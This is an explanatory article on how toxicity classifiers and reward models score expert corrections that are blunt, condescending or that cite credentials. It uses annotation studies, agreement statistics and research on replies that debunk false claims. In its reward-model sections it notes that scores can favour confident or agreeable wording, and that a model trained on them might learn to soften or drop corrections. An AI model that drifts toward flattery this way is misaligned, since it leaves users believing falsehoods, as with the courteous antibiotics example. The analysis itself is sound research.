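# How toxicity classifiers and reward models treat confident expert correction and appeals to credentials

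## What these systems score, and why tone and harm can come apart

Toxicity classifiers and reward models are machine-learning systems that score text. A toxicity classifier's score estimates how rude, insulting or hostile readers would find the text. Websites use it to sort or block comments, and AI developers use it to clean training data. A reward model's score estimates how strongly people would prefer one AI answer to another, and developers use it to train the system that writes the answers.

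Toxicity and reward scores measure tone and preference, which site operators and developers use as proxies for qualities that are harder to measure, such as truth and harm. A proxy works only as long as it correlates with what it is meant to measure. That correlation fails when somebody who knows a subject corrects a false claim bluntly, condescendingly, or by mentioning a medical degree. Such a correction may keep a reader from a bad decision even though its manner puts people off. The correlation also fails when a falsehood is kindly worded.

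### How a toxicity classifier is made

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Because this definition concerns a comment's effect on readers, the comment's accuracy doesn't determine whether it is toxic.

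*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Jigsaw's project to a meeting between its developers and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. The developers concluded that abuse silences people, so they set out to detect language that drives people out of conversations, a goal that does not depend on whether a comment is true.

To get examples, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. According to Rieder and Skop, the instructions covered rude, disrespectful and unreasonable comments, and also any comment "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE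 API*, point out that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas under the instructions either was enough. A worker could therefore label a correction toxic because it sounded rude, even if they didn't expect it to make anyone leave.

A model then learns to predict the labels. For a later version of the service, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a neural network on 38 million labelled records drawn from comments that websites had sent in. The network's only input is the comment's characters, so any wording that tends to accompany "toxic" labels can raise a comment's score, even if it wasn't the raters' reason for the label. In a well-known case, an early model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, along with other harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. Google's *Pinpointing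 the Bias* attributes the error to the training set, where most comments with such terms carried toxic labels. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles containing the same terms as non-toxic examples. Stock phrases from heated corrections, such as "you clearly don't understand", could in principle raise scores in the same way, but this would need to be tested.

Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score of 0.7 means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets it to mean that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Jigsaw's public data make that reading plausible. VentureBeat reported in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* that 3 to 10 people rated each comment in one large collection, and a model can be trained to predict the share who called it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues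 reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. No real forum has that mixture, so the score does not correspond to a share of actual readers. It is safer to treat the scores as a rough ranking. They also don't measure severity, so a mildly rude comment that everybody notices could score higher than a vicious one that half the readers miss.

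Each site's operator decides what happens to a comment with a given score. For Coral Talk, comment software for publishers, The Coral Project set a default threshold of 0.8, above which the software rejects a comment, and each site can change the threshold. *El País* warns writers before they post. A tool that Jigsaw developed with *The New York Times* lets moderators act on batches of comments with similar scores. Jigsaw discourages fully automatic moderation because models will always make some mistakes. The same brusque correction might therefore be rejected on one site, prompt a warning on another and be published on a third.

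At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and researchers came to depend on it too. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration.

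Perspective's approach will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, while Llama Guard, an open model, applies a written policy that the operator supplies. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that, on a collection of tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with the highest category score from OpenAI's service. A finding about one of these classifiers is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of how the others behave.

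### How a reward model is made

A reward model is trained on comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers commonly keep only which answer the person picked, so the data don't show how much better it was or why.

A second language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then reads the prompt together with an answer and gives it a score, r. Developers tie the scores to the human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

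P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal reward scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to about 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no probability, and a single score means nothing on its own. During training, the penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer is two points ahead and about 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

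This formula has no term for accuracy. Scores rise with accuracy if people pick answers for being accurate, but they rise just as much with confident wording or agreement if people pick answers for those qualities. Some systems do include correctness directly. Outcome reward models learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong, which suits school mathematics better than open conversation. Other developers use a language model as the judge. One prompt for such a judge, reprinted by Lambert, lists accuracy among the criteria, along with helpfulness, depth and creativity. It includes warnings against favouring longer answers or a particular order of presentation, but none about confident or polite wording.

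A reward model receives the user's message along with the answer, whereas Perspective receives only the comment it scores. The reward model's score can therefore depend on whether the answer contradicts the user.

The simplest way to use the scores is to have a language model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest, which is called best-of-N sampling. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected answers. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of that drift. A smaller β lets the model drift further in exchange for a higher score. The cycle can run for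 thousands of batches or more, so even a slight bias in the scores towards one manner of speaking can influence the model many times.

### Six replies to one false claim

Suppose someone writes in an online discussion that antibiotics cure flu. The claim is false because a virus causes flu, and antibiotics act on bacteria. Six possible replies follow.

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain correction | Antibiotics don't cure flu. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. |
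| Hedged correction | I may be wrong, but I don't think antibiotics cure flu. As far as I know, a virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. |
| Correction by a self-described physician | I'm a physician. Antibiotics don't cure flu. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. |
| Condescending correction | Let me put this in simple terms for you. Antibiotics don't cure flu. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. |
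| Correction with an insult | Antibiotics don't cure flu, you idiot. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. |
| Courteous falsehood | Thank you for raising this! Antibiotics do cure flu, so it's well worth asking for some. I hope you feel better soon. |

The plain correction is already assertive because it states its claim without expressing doubt, but it isn't rude. The hedged correction gives the same medical information with phrases that signal uncertainty. These hedges always change how much the writer is claiming, as well as the tone, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the matter is still open.

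An appeal to credentials offers a qualification as a reason to believe a claim. Saying "I'm a physician" doesn't judge the other person, and it helps a reader who can't evaluate the biology decide whether to believe the claim. It also adds a second factual claim, which neither the reader nor a classifier can check from the text. If the writer isn't a physician, the reply contains a falsehood even though its medical information is correct.

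Condescension is a tone that assumes superiority and implies that the other person is ignorant or naive. It is hard to identify from particular words because it need not be openly negative and may include insincere praise. In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) describe the speaker as presuming a higher status than the listener, who thinks this presumption is wrong. "Let me put this in simple terms for you" is considerate when a paediatrician says it to a ten-year-old but grating when one adult says it to a stranger. A classifier that sees one comment at a time has little information to distinguish these cases.

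Incivility, the broader concept, is a breach of the norms of respectful discussion. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, define its political form as hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous language directed at opponents, institutions or social groups. The insult plainly breaches norms of respect, and the condescending correction arguably does. Whether a text counts as uncivil depends heavily on the threshold used. When Törnberg and Chueri graded politicians' tweets from 0 to 3, about 22% contained at least some incivility, but severe incivility never made up more than a small fraction of the total. Toxicity scores are also not a reliable measure of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from members of the US Congress in which Perspective, at the best possible threshold, reached an F1 of only 0.33 against human coding.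 F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Harm is an effect on people. *Defining Health Misinformation*, an analysis of how researchers use that term, lists undesirable health choices, poor health outcomes, strained relationships and polarisation among the consequences. The courteous falsehood carries the medical risk, since a reader with flu may seek out a drug that cannot treat it, and the good wishes don't reduce that risk. The insult does a different kind of harm, because it can hurt its target and may persuade bystanders to keep quiet, which was Jigsaw's concern from the start. Perspective's definition of toxicity covers the insult but not the courteous falsehood, and the condescending correction falls somewhere in between.

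Tone is in the text, and a classifier can score it in a fraction of a second. Scoring truth would be much harder. *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* notes that platforms are not in a position to determine for themselves whether a post is factual, so they leave that judgement to outside fact-checkers, who tend to use graded scales instead of a simple true or false.

Tone does have some relation to accuracy. Mosleh, Cole and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges*, analysed about 8.7 million posts from 6,832 Twitter users and 14,617 true and false headlines, and found substantial positive associations between misinformation and harmful language. Coe and colleagues, however, examined more than 6,400 comments on a local newspaper's website and found that uncivil commenters were no less likely than civil ones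 to support their claims with evidence. These results are compatible, because people can cite evidence and still be wrong. A tendency across millions of posts is also weak evidence that one angry reply from somebody who knows the subject is false.

### What the evidence has to answer

The suspicion that these systems penalise experts for their manner raises three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

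The clearest way to test whether tone changes the score when the content stays fixed is to use a matched pair, two texts that differ in only one feature. The plain and condescending corrections come close, since they differ by one opening sentence. The plain and hedged corrections are a worse pair because the hedges change the claim as well as the tone.

A condescending opening could raise a correction's toxicity score and still leave it far below 0.8, so a site with Coral Talk's default setting would publish the comment anyway. Experts may also rarely write that way. Finding out whether the effect falls on accurate corrections would require collecting real corrections, checking which are accurate, and counting the false positives, which are acceptable texts that a classifier flags. Reward models offer no such margin when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several answers, because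 even a tiny difference in score can decide which one the user sees.

Toxicity classifiers and reward models may change what people and language models go on to say. If a site holds back a physician's reply, the physician might reword it, post it elsewhere or give up answering. A language model might learn to soften its corrections or to stop making them. Researchers cannot tell from scores alone which of these happens. They need to follow what people write after moderators step in, and to compare models before and after training.

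## What annotators are asked to call condescending

Which comments a classifier labels condescending depends on the question its annotators answered. The fullest public record of such a question comes with the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, a collection of newspaper comments presented in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore et al., 2020). Three of the paper's authors worked at Google or Jigsaw.

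### The Unhealthy Comments Corpus

The corpus contains 44,355 comments of up to 250 characters from the website of the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper. A pool of 588 crowd workers labelled them. At least three people read each comment, and up to five did when the first readers disagreed. They spent an average of 12 to 13 seconds on each comment, without seeing the article or the rest of the thread.

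In those seconds an annotator read the comment and answered up to eight questions. The broadest was whether the comment had a place in a healthy online conversation. The instructions described such a conversation as one held in good faith, without excessive hostility, and generally inviting engagement. A healthy comment did not have to be friendly, grammatical or free of vulgarity. Other questions covered sarcasm, unfair generalisations, needless hostility and intent to insult or provoke.

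Annotators read that a condescending comment will generally "assume an attitude of superiority" and imply that the other person is "ignorant, child-like, naive, or unintelligent", and will usually imply that nobody should take that person seriously. A dismissive comment was defined as one that "rejects or ridicules another comment without good reason", or tries to push the other commenter out of the conversation. Annotators also read a note that disagreement is not necessarily dismissive.

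That note addressed a problem from early trials, in which annotators often mistook polite disagreement for dismissiveness. Price and colleagues also responded by including one test comment, whose answers they had settled themselves, in every batch of seven. They removed annotators who scored below 78% on these tests and discarded all their work. Longer, more exact definitions did not make annotators agree more in the trials, so the final questionnaire relies mostly on what people already take the words to mean.

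### How an accurate correction can qualify

The plain correction in the earlier example, "Antibiotics don't cure flu," implies that the other person doesn't know what antibiotics do. "Ignorant" can mean lacking one piece of knowledge or lacking knowledge in general, and the questionnaire left annotators to choose. An annotator who chose the narrow meaning could reasonably tick "condescending" for almost any correction, since correcting people means telling them they got something wrong.

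The definition also mentions superiority, so a neutral statement of fact should not count as condescending. However, someone who opens with "I'm a physician" is claiming to know more than the other person, and an annotator may read that as superiority. The words "generally" and "usually" also mean that no single element is required, including superiority. An annotator who applies the definition strictly would label only the reply that begins "Let me put this in simple terms for you", while one who applies it loosely might also label the physician's reply.

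Price and colleagues told annotators to do their best to ignore their own opinion of a comment's substance. This is sensible, because people would otherwise label whatever they disagreed with, but it also means that a true correction and a false one in the same tone should get the same answer on condescension. The dismissiveness question conflicts with this instruction, because an annotator can hardly decide whether a comment rejects another "without good reason" without some view of the substance. Annotators also couldn't see the comment being rejected.

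The corpus therefore records what readers perceive. It has no labels for whether a comment is accurate or whether its author knows the subject, so it can't be used on its own to measure how often annotators call knowledgeable people condescending. The 250-character limit probably also excludes many of the best corrections, since an explanation with a source is easily longer than that.

The label is broad. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021), a follow-up study of the corpus, reprints a comment that annotators called condescending. The comment, which includes the line "You're just another pouting SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", a jibe at progressives) and a joke about participation trophies, mocks its target without correcting any fact. If such examples were typical, a model trained on them would learn mostly about mockery, but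 one example can't show whether they are.

### How far annotators agreed

Condescension was the commonest of the six specific faults. Annotators found it in 5.5% of comments, while they judged 7.5% unhealthy overall. The labels were far from unanimous, though, and Price and colleagues measured the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

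An alpha of 1 means annotators always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. For condescension it was 0.36. Suppose, for illustration, that 5.5% of all answers were "yes". Two answers picked at random would then differ about 10.4% of the time. With an alpha of 0.36, two people reading the same comment would differ 64% as often, or about 6.7% of the time. This sounds like good agreement only because nearly all answers are "no". When one annotator says "yes", another would agree only about 40% of the time.

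Annotators agreed even less on whether a comment was healthy, with an alpha of 0.26. If one annotator called a comment unhealthy, the chance that a second would agree was roughly a third, by the same arithmetic. Social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and seldom accept less than 0.667.

Price and colleagues reply that this standard suits tasks with a right answer, and that sensible people can hear the same sentence differently. They have a point, and datasets of sarcasm and hate speech show similar levels of agreement. But if annotators disagree because reasonable readers differ, then whether a borderline correction is labelled "condescending" depends a good deal on which three to five people read it.

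### How well a model predicts the label

Price and colleagues also trained a classifier on the corpus, using BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They judged it by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen comment that annotators called condescending higher than a randomly chosen one that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

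BERT reached 0.78 for condescension. The team estimated human performance by comparing one annotator's answers with the combined verdict of the others, which gave 0.72. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) adapted PaLM 62B, a larger Google language model, to the same labels and reached 0.84 with 2,000 training examples.

| Label | Share of comments | Alpha | AUC, one annotator | AUC, BERT | AUC, PaLM 62B |
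|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Condescending | 5.5% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Generalisation | 2.0% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Unhealthy | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

These models are better than people at predicting what a small group of annotators will say, which is a different skill from understanding condescension. The comparison also favours the models, because an annotator can only answer "yes" or "no", while a model gives a graded score that can separate clear cases from doubtful ones.

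A classifier with a decent AUC can still be a poor filter. Annotators judged about 55 of every 1,000 comments condescending. A model of roughly BERT's quality might catch 60% of these while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest, so it would flag 33 condescending comments and 189 others. Price and colleagues warn against using the corpus for automatic moderation without human intervention, and suggest milder uses such as showing writers how a reader might take their comment.

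Others may be less careful, because building a condescension classifier now takes little data. Mozes and colleagues needed only 80 labelled examples to reach an AUC of 0.80, already above BERT's. They see this as a way for small forums to enforce their own policies. A forum could just as easily label every flat contradiction in its 80 examples as condescending and get a classifier that does the same.

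### Condescending, but seldom toxic

In their results section, Price and colleagues report that the "unhealthy" label correlated significantly with antagonism and hostility but very little with the other attributes, including condescension. They infer that the annotators had a broad idea of healthy conversation that included most condescending comments.

The paper's conclusion instead describes the six attributes as "mostly correlated with unhealthy contributions", but the results section is the better guide because it names the attributes for which the link is strong. Price and colleagues computed the correlations only among comments with at least one of the six faults. A weak correlation therefore means that a condescending comment was not much more likely to count as unhealthy than a comment with some other fault, such as sarcasm. It could still be more likely to count as unhealthy than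 a comment with no fault.

The annotators also answered every question on one form, so the list of faults may have made them more likely to call a condescending comment unhealthy. Price and colleagues acknowledge this risk. That bias would raise the correlation, which makes the weak result more striking.

Condescension also correlated only weakly with Perspective's toxicity score, which Price and colleagues take as a sign that their subtler labels capture something other than overt toxicity. The follow-up study found similar evidence using VADER, a tool that rates how positive or negative wording is. Condescending comments scored close to neutral, much like healthy ones, while hostile comments were the most negative. A general toxicity classifier that responds to insults and swearing will therefore miss a lot of condescension.

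If Perspective barely tracks condescension, it is unlikely to reliably silence condescending experts. But a condescending opening might still raise the score of an otherwise identical correction modestly every time, and a correlation across thousands of unrelated comments could easily hide that effect.

### What context adds

The annotators of the Unhealthy Comments Corpus judged each comment alone. Wang and Potts argued that condescension is often impossible to judge this way, so they built their corpus, TalkDown, from exchanges. They searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 for replies that quoted part of an earlier comment and used a word such as "condescending", which gave about 66,000 pairs. Crowd workers then read a sample of the comments together with the replies, to filter out cases where the reply made no real accusation. This left 4,992 labelled pairs, 65.2% of them condescending.

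Agreement was higher than in the newspaper corpus, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.593. Like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But the task was easier, because the annotators could see that somebody had already complained.

TalkDown finds its examples of condescension through complaints, so its labels reflect who objected as well as what the writer said. This is a drawback for studying experts. If a doctor corrects someone who is wrong about antibiotics and the person replies "that's condescending", the exchange can enter the dataset as an example of condescension, whether the doctor was rude or simply right. If the person doesn't object, the same correction can enter only among the randomly drawn pairs that serve as examples of ordinary talk.

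To test whether context helps, Wang and Potts gave BERT either the quoted passage alone or the passage with the text before it. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for condescending and ordinary passages. Context raised the score from 0.650 to 0.684 on a test set with twenty ordinary passages for every condescending one, and from 0.640 to 0.654 on a balanced set. Wang and Potts call the models with context "far superior", which overstates gains of this size.

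The context in this test was also narrow. It included only the earlier part of the same comment, not the message being answered or any information about either person's status, so the experiment probably understates how much full context would help.

Studies of toxicity offer better evidence on how the preceding message affects ratings. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed new raters 10,000 comments from news sites, each with the comment it answered. Earlier raters had judged the same comments alone. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Most of the shifts were small, and 94.7% of comments kept the same label when the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic. Some of the change may come from the new raters rather than from the context. A smaller experiment,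 *Toxicity Detection* (2020), found the opposite tendency, but only 13 of its 250 comments changed label, nine of them towards toxic.

The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that replies look somewhat ruder when readers can't see what provoked them. Corrections should be especially prone to this. "No, that's completely false" sounds brusque by itself but fairly mild under a claim that antibiotics cure flu. But this is a guess, because neither experiment looked at corrections separately.

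### When a language model is the annotator

Researchers increasingly use large language models for labelling. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same four-level toxicity question that human raters had answered for 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the human majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

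The word "you" is itself part of why Haiku flags comments as toxic. Haiku classified the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". In a larger test, Yue made the same kind of replacement in clearly non-toxic comments deep in reply threads, and Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. The original and edited comments are close to matched pairs, although the edit also turns a remark to someone into a remark about someone. Yue therefore had another Claude model paraphrase the comments while keeping their tone and politeness, and found much the same gap.

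Haiku still flagged many replies when it was shown the preceding comment. Human raters who saw that comment called only 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who had not seen it.

Yue studied toxicity, not condescension, but the results may still be relevant to corrections, which are usually replies to someone and can naturally begin with "you've misread the study". If developers train new classifiers on labels like Haiku's, those classifiers could flag direct corrections more often than classifiers trained on human labels do. An expert could avoid some of this by writing "that misreads the study" instead.

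### Whose idea of good manners?

Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, objects to the categories themselves, which the work discussed so far takes for granted when it examines how well people and models apply them. Chronis argues that the technology industry defines toxicity through a set of opposites, in which civil, healthy and rational language is approved and contrasted with toxic, unhealthy and emotional language. Chronis calls the outlook behind this approval a "referentialist" language ideology, which treats language as a means of conveying facts and undervalues other uses, such as expressing a feeling or showing which group the speaker belongs to.

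As evidence, Chronis examines a dataset for "detoxifying" text, in which each rewritten sentence must keep the original's factual content. The rewriting neglects the original's expressive and social functions. Chronis concludes that toxicity research helps create the category it sets out to detect, and that it may reinforce norms that exclude people while serving the platforms' commercial interests. Tech Policy Press' *examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* reports a related complaint from researchers, that such words let companies pose as diagnosing a problem instead of being responsible for it. Berezin and Crespi (2025) make the more technical objection that most detection models wrongly treat toxicity as a property of the text itself.

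The Unhealthy Comments Corpus questionnaire partly supports Chronis. It describes healthy conversation as generally focused on "substance and ideas", which is close to Chronis's ideal. But it also told annotators that a healthy comment need not be friendly, intellectual or free of vulgarity. The annotators rated most condescending comments as healthy, so their standard was looser than the one Chronis attributes to the industry.

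The argument also doesn't help every expert. Someone who calmly states that antibiotics act on bacteria is almost the ideal speaker under a referentialist ideology. That ideology disadvantages people who write with anger or contempt, whether or not they are experts, and a "detoxified" version of their correction would at least keep the medical facts.

Another way to question the usual labels is to look for harm in the complaint about tone. *Tone policing* means dismissing a message for how it is expressed, without engaging with its content. Ray-Avalani set out to detect it on Twitter in *Constructing a Linguistic Classifier of Tone Policing*, a student project at Northwestern University. Ray-Avalani wrote grammatical patterns for phrases such as "why are you so angry", ran them over nearly two million replies, and found about 2,500 matches. Human annotators then labeled 1,047 of these, with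 Ray-Avalani alone doing most of the labeling.

Without the preceding tweet, 440 of the 1,047 replies were too ambiguous to label. Adding that tweet reduced the number to 77, and most of the resolved cases turned out not to be tone policing. A small language model trained on the final labels was right about 86% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Its training labels were largely one person's judgement, and the patterns had already selected the tweets, so its accuracy on ordinary conversation could be much lower.

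The project does show a gap in what classifiers detect. Ray-Avalani gave two existing hate-speech models the sentence "you have a rude and arrogant way of speaking", and both rated it acceptable, reasonably, since it isn't hate speech. But if somebody sends that sentence to a doctor instead of an answer about antibiotics, it lets a false claim stand, and its wording contains little that an ordinary classifier would flag.

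The idea of tone policing needs care when the person whose tone is criticized is an expert. Most of the research that Ray-Avalani draws on concerns people with little power, such as Black women whose anger about discrimination became an excuse not to listen to them. A physician talking down to a patient is in nearly the opposite position. Ray-Avalani's working definition doesn't require a difference in power, so it could cover the physician, but objecting to the physician's tone isn't necessarily as wrong as it was in the original examples. It also matters whether the person complaining ignores the correction. Someone who accepts that antibiotics don't cure flu and still asks for a kinder tone isn't tone policing under this definition.

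A direct reply to all of these objections is that condescension drives people out of discussions. If it does, it fits Perspective's definition of toxicity, and annotators are right to mark it even when the condescending person is factually correct. Price and colleagues say many of the comments that deter people are subtle, and suggest that condescension hurts more in public and among strangers. Wang and Potts say it can end dialogues and split communities.

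Neither team measured whether people left, and the firmer evidence concerns behaviour worse than condescension. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) cites research in which people withdrew from debates or censored themselves because of online hate speech. It would be rash to assume that "let me put this in simple terms for you" has the same effect, but condescension could plausibly drive people away too. Somebody who has just looked foolish in front of strangers has a good reason not to ask the next question, and people with mistaken beliefs about medicine are the ones a physician would most like to keep talking to. Testing this would mean giving people the same correction in a plain and a condescending version and seeing who comes back.

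## How real corrections of false claims are scored and misclassified

Annotators' labels determine what a classifier learns, but they don't show how it handles the corrections people post. Some researchers have collected large numbers of real corrections and measured their tone. Others have given classifiers corrections that ought to pass and counted how many the classifiers flagged. The first method can show that corrections tend to score high for toxicity, but a high score isn't necessarily a mistake, because many people who correct strangers online also insult them.

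### Replies to false tweets about COVID-19

Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues (2022), in *This is Fake News*, collected the largest set of scores. They started with tweets containing false claims about COVID-19. About 10,000 came from earlier datasets in which fact-checkers or experts had judged each tweet, and another 333,470 linked to one of 674 websites known for misinformation. They then gathered 1.25 million direct replies and about 527,000 quote tweets, which repost a tweet with a comment.

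Crowd workers labelled 10,000 of these responses as "debunking" or "other", and a model trained on their labels classified the rest. It labelled 44.8% of the replies and 24.1% of the quote tweets as debunking. The median Perspective score was 0.411 for debunking responses and 0.116 for the others.

That is a big gap, but the labelling guide accounts for some of it. The guide listed four kinds of debunking: pointing out a fake, refuting it with logic, ordering the author to retract, and insulting the author. One of its examples was "You are mad, liar." A response like that raises the toxicity of the debunking group whether or not it corrects anything. The other group included people who agreed with the false tweet, and "thank" and "love" were among its most typical words, so the gap partly reflects a comparison of insults with friendly replies.

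Miyazaki and colleagues acknowledge that an insult isn't always a debunking. They don't report how many responses fell under each of the four headings, so readers can't calculate the median without the insults. The model's F1 was about 0.8, so it made a fair number of mistakes. If it learned that hostile replies usually count as debunking, it will have made the problem worse by mislabeling other hostile replies as debunking.

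Ma, He and colleagues (2023) define corrections in the same way in *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter*, where they counted 690,047 replies as countering vaccine misinformation. Their definition covers insults to the person who posted, such as "you are born to lie", and mild questions, such as a request for a reference. This did little harm in their study of which false tweets attract replies, but anyone who ran a toxicity classifier over their dataset would get an inflated average toxicity score for corrections.

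Even with the insults included, half of the debunking responses scored below 0.411, well under Coral Talk's default threshold of 0.8. The median doesn't show how many responses scored above 0.8, which is the number needed to estimate how many corrections would be blocked.

The "debunking" label also doesn't mean that a reply was accurate. Miyazaki and colleagues assumed that everything from the suspicious websites was false, although they note that some of it, such as infection figures, may have been true. They also didn't check whether the replies were accurate. The most frequent debunkers were strongly partisan. In a network of which top debunkers followed one another, a conservative cluster and a liberal cluster together made up about 91% of the accounts.

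The average depends heavily on how researchers pick their corrections. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* gives lower figures for Twitter, roughly 0.15 around the 2016 US presidential election and 0.25 around the 2020 one, and about 0.30 for Reddit at both times. These figures are weak evidence about corrections because the researchers searched for posts with terms such as "fact check", "debunk" and "fake news", so they counted people who dismissed accurate news reports as fake news alongside people who corrected real errors. They also merged each user's posts before scoring them and had no comparison group of ordinary posts.

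### Rudeness and evidence, judged by hand

Human judges can label replies for rudeness and for evidence separately, which a toxicity score can't do. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023) needed such labels to train a program that writes polite corrections. They chose four false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, including that the vaccines alter DNA and that they contain microchips. A model picked out replies that seemed to express disbelief, and people read them all and kept the 754 that actually opposed the claim.

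| Label | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | 288 | 38% |
| Neutral | 415 | 55% |
| Polite | 51 | 7% |
| Gives evidence | 181 | 24% |
| Gives no evidence | 573 | 76% |
| Explicitly refutes the claim | 588 | 78% |

The most common tone was neutral. In their introduction, He and colleagues cite earlier research that found two out of three corrections are rude and offer no fact-checking evidence. The replies in their own data were milder, but rude ones still outnumbered polite ones by more than five to one.

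More replies lacked evidence than were rude. Even if all 288 rude replies lacked evidence, at least 285 of the other 466 did too. He et al. don't report how the two labels overlap, so it is unclear whether people who gave evidence were more courteous than those who didn't.

Two students labelled the replies and agreed on 78% of a trial batch of 50. The set probably includes some bare insults, because one reply the team reprints is "You are born to speak nothing but lies." In testing, the model that picked the candidates missed about three in ten disbelieving replies. If it missed gentle corrections more often than angry ones, the true share of rude replies would be lower than 38%.

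He and colleagues describe the people who wrote these replies as ordinary, non-expert users but didn't check their occupations, so a few could be physicians. The researchers also didn't run a toxicity classifier on the replies, so we don't know how one would score the 415 neutral corrections, which human readers didn't find rude.

### Counterspeech in hate communities

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) measured corrections of hateful claims on Reddit in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*. They studied 104 subreddits, or Reddit forums, devoted to hostility towards groups such as women or Black people. They looked at newcomers whose first comment contained hate speech and the replies they received. A language model sorted the replies into hate speech, counterspeech and everything else.

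On average, counterspeech scored about 88% higher on Perspective than replies in the same forums that were neither counterspeech nor hate speech. If those other replies averaged 0.20, counterspeech would average about 0.38. Replies containing hate speech scored even higher. Hickey and colleagues describe counterspeech as "88% more toxic", which sounds too exact because Perspective's scores give only a rough ranking.

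Hickey and colleagues suspected that the result might be explained by the fact that people who oppose hate speech often have to repeat some of it. They deleted passages formatted as quotations from the replies, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and scored the replies again. The average scores hardly changed. Only a few slurs were among the thousand words most characteristic of counterspeech, so there was little to remove.

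Quoted slurs are therefore unlikely to be causing the high scores, but other repeated language could still contribute. A reply can restate a hateful claim without quotation formatting or slurs, as in "Women aren't too stupid to vote." It can also name the group under attack, and toxicity classifiers have in the past given higher scores to text containing such names.

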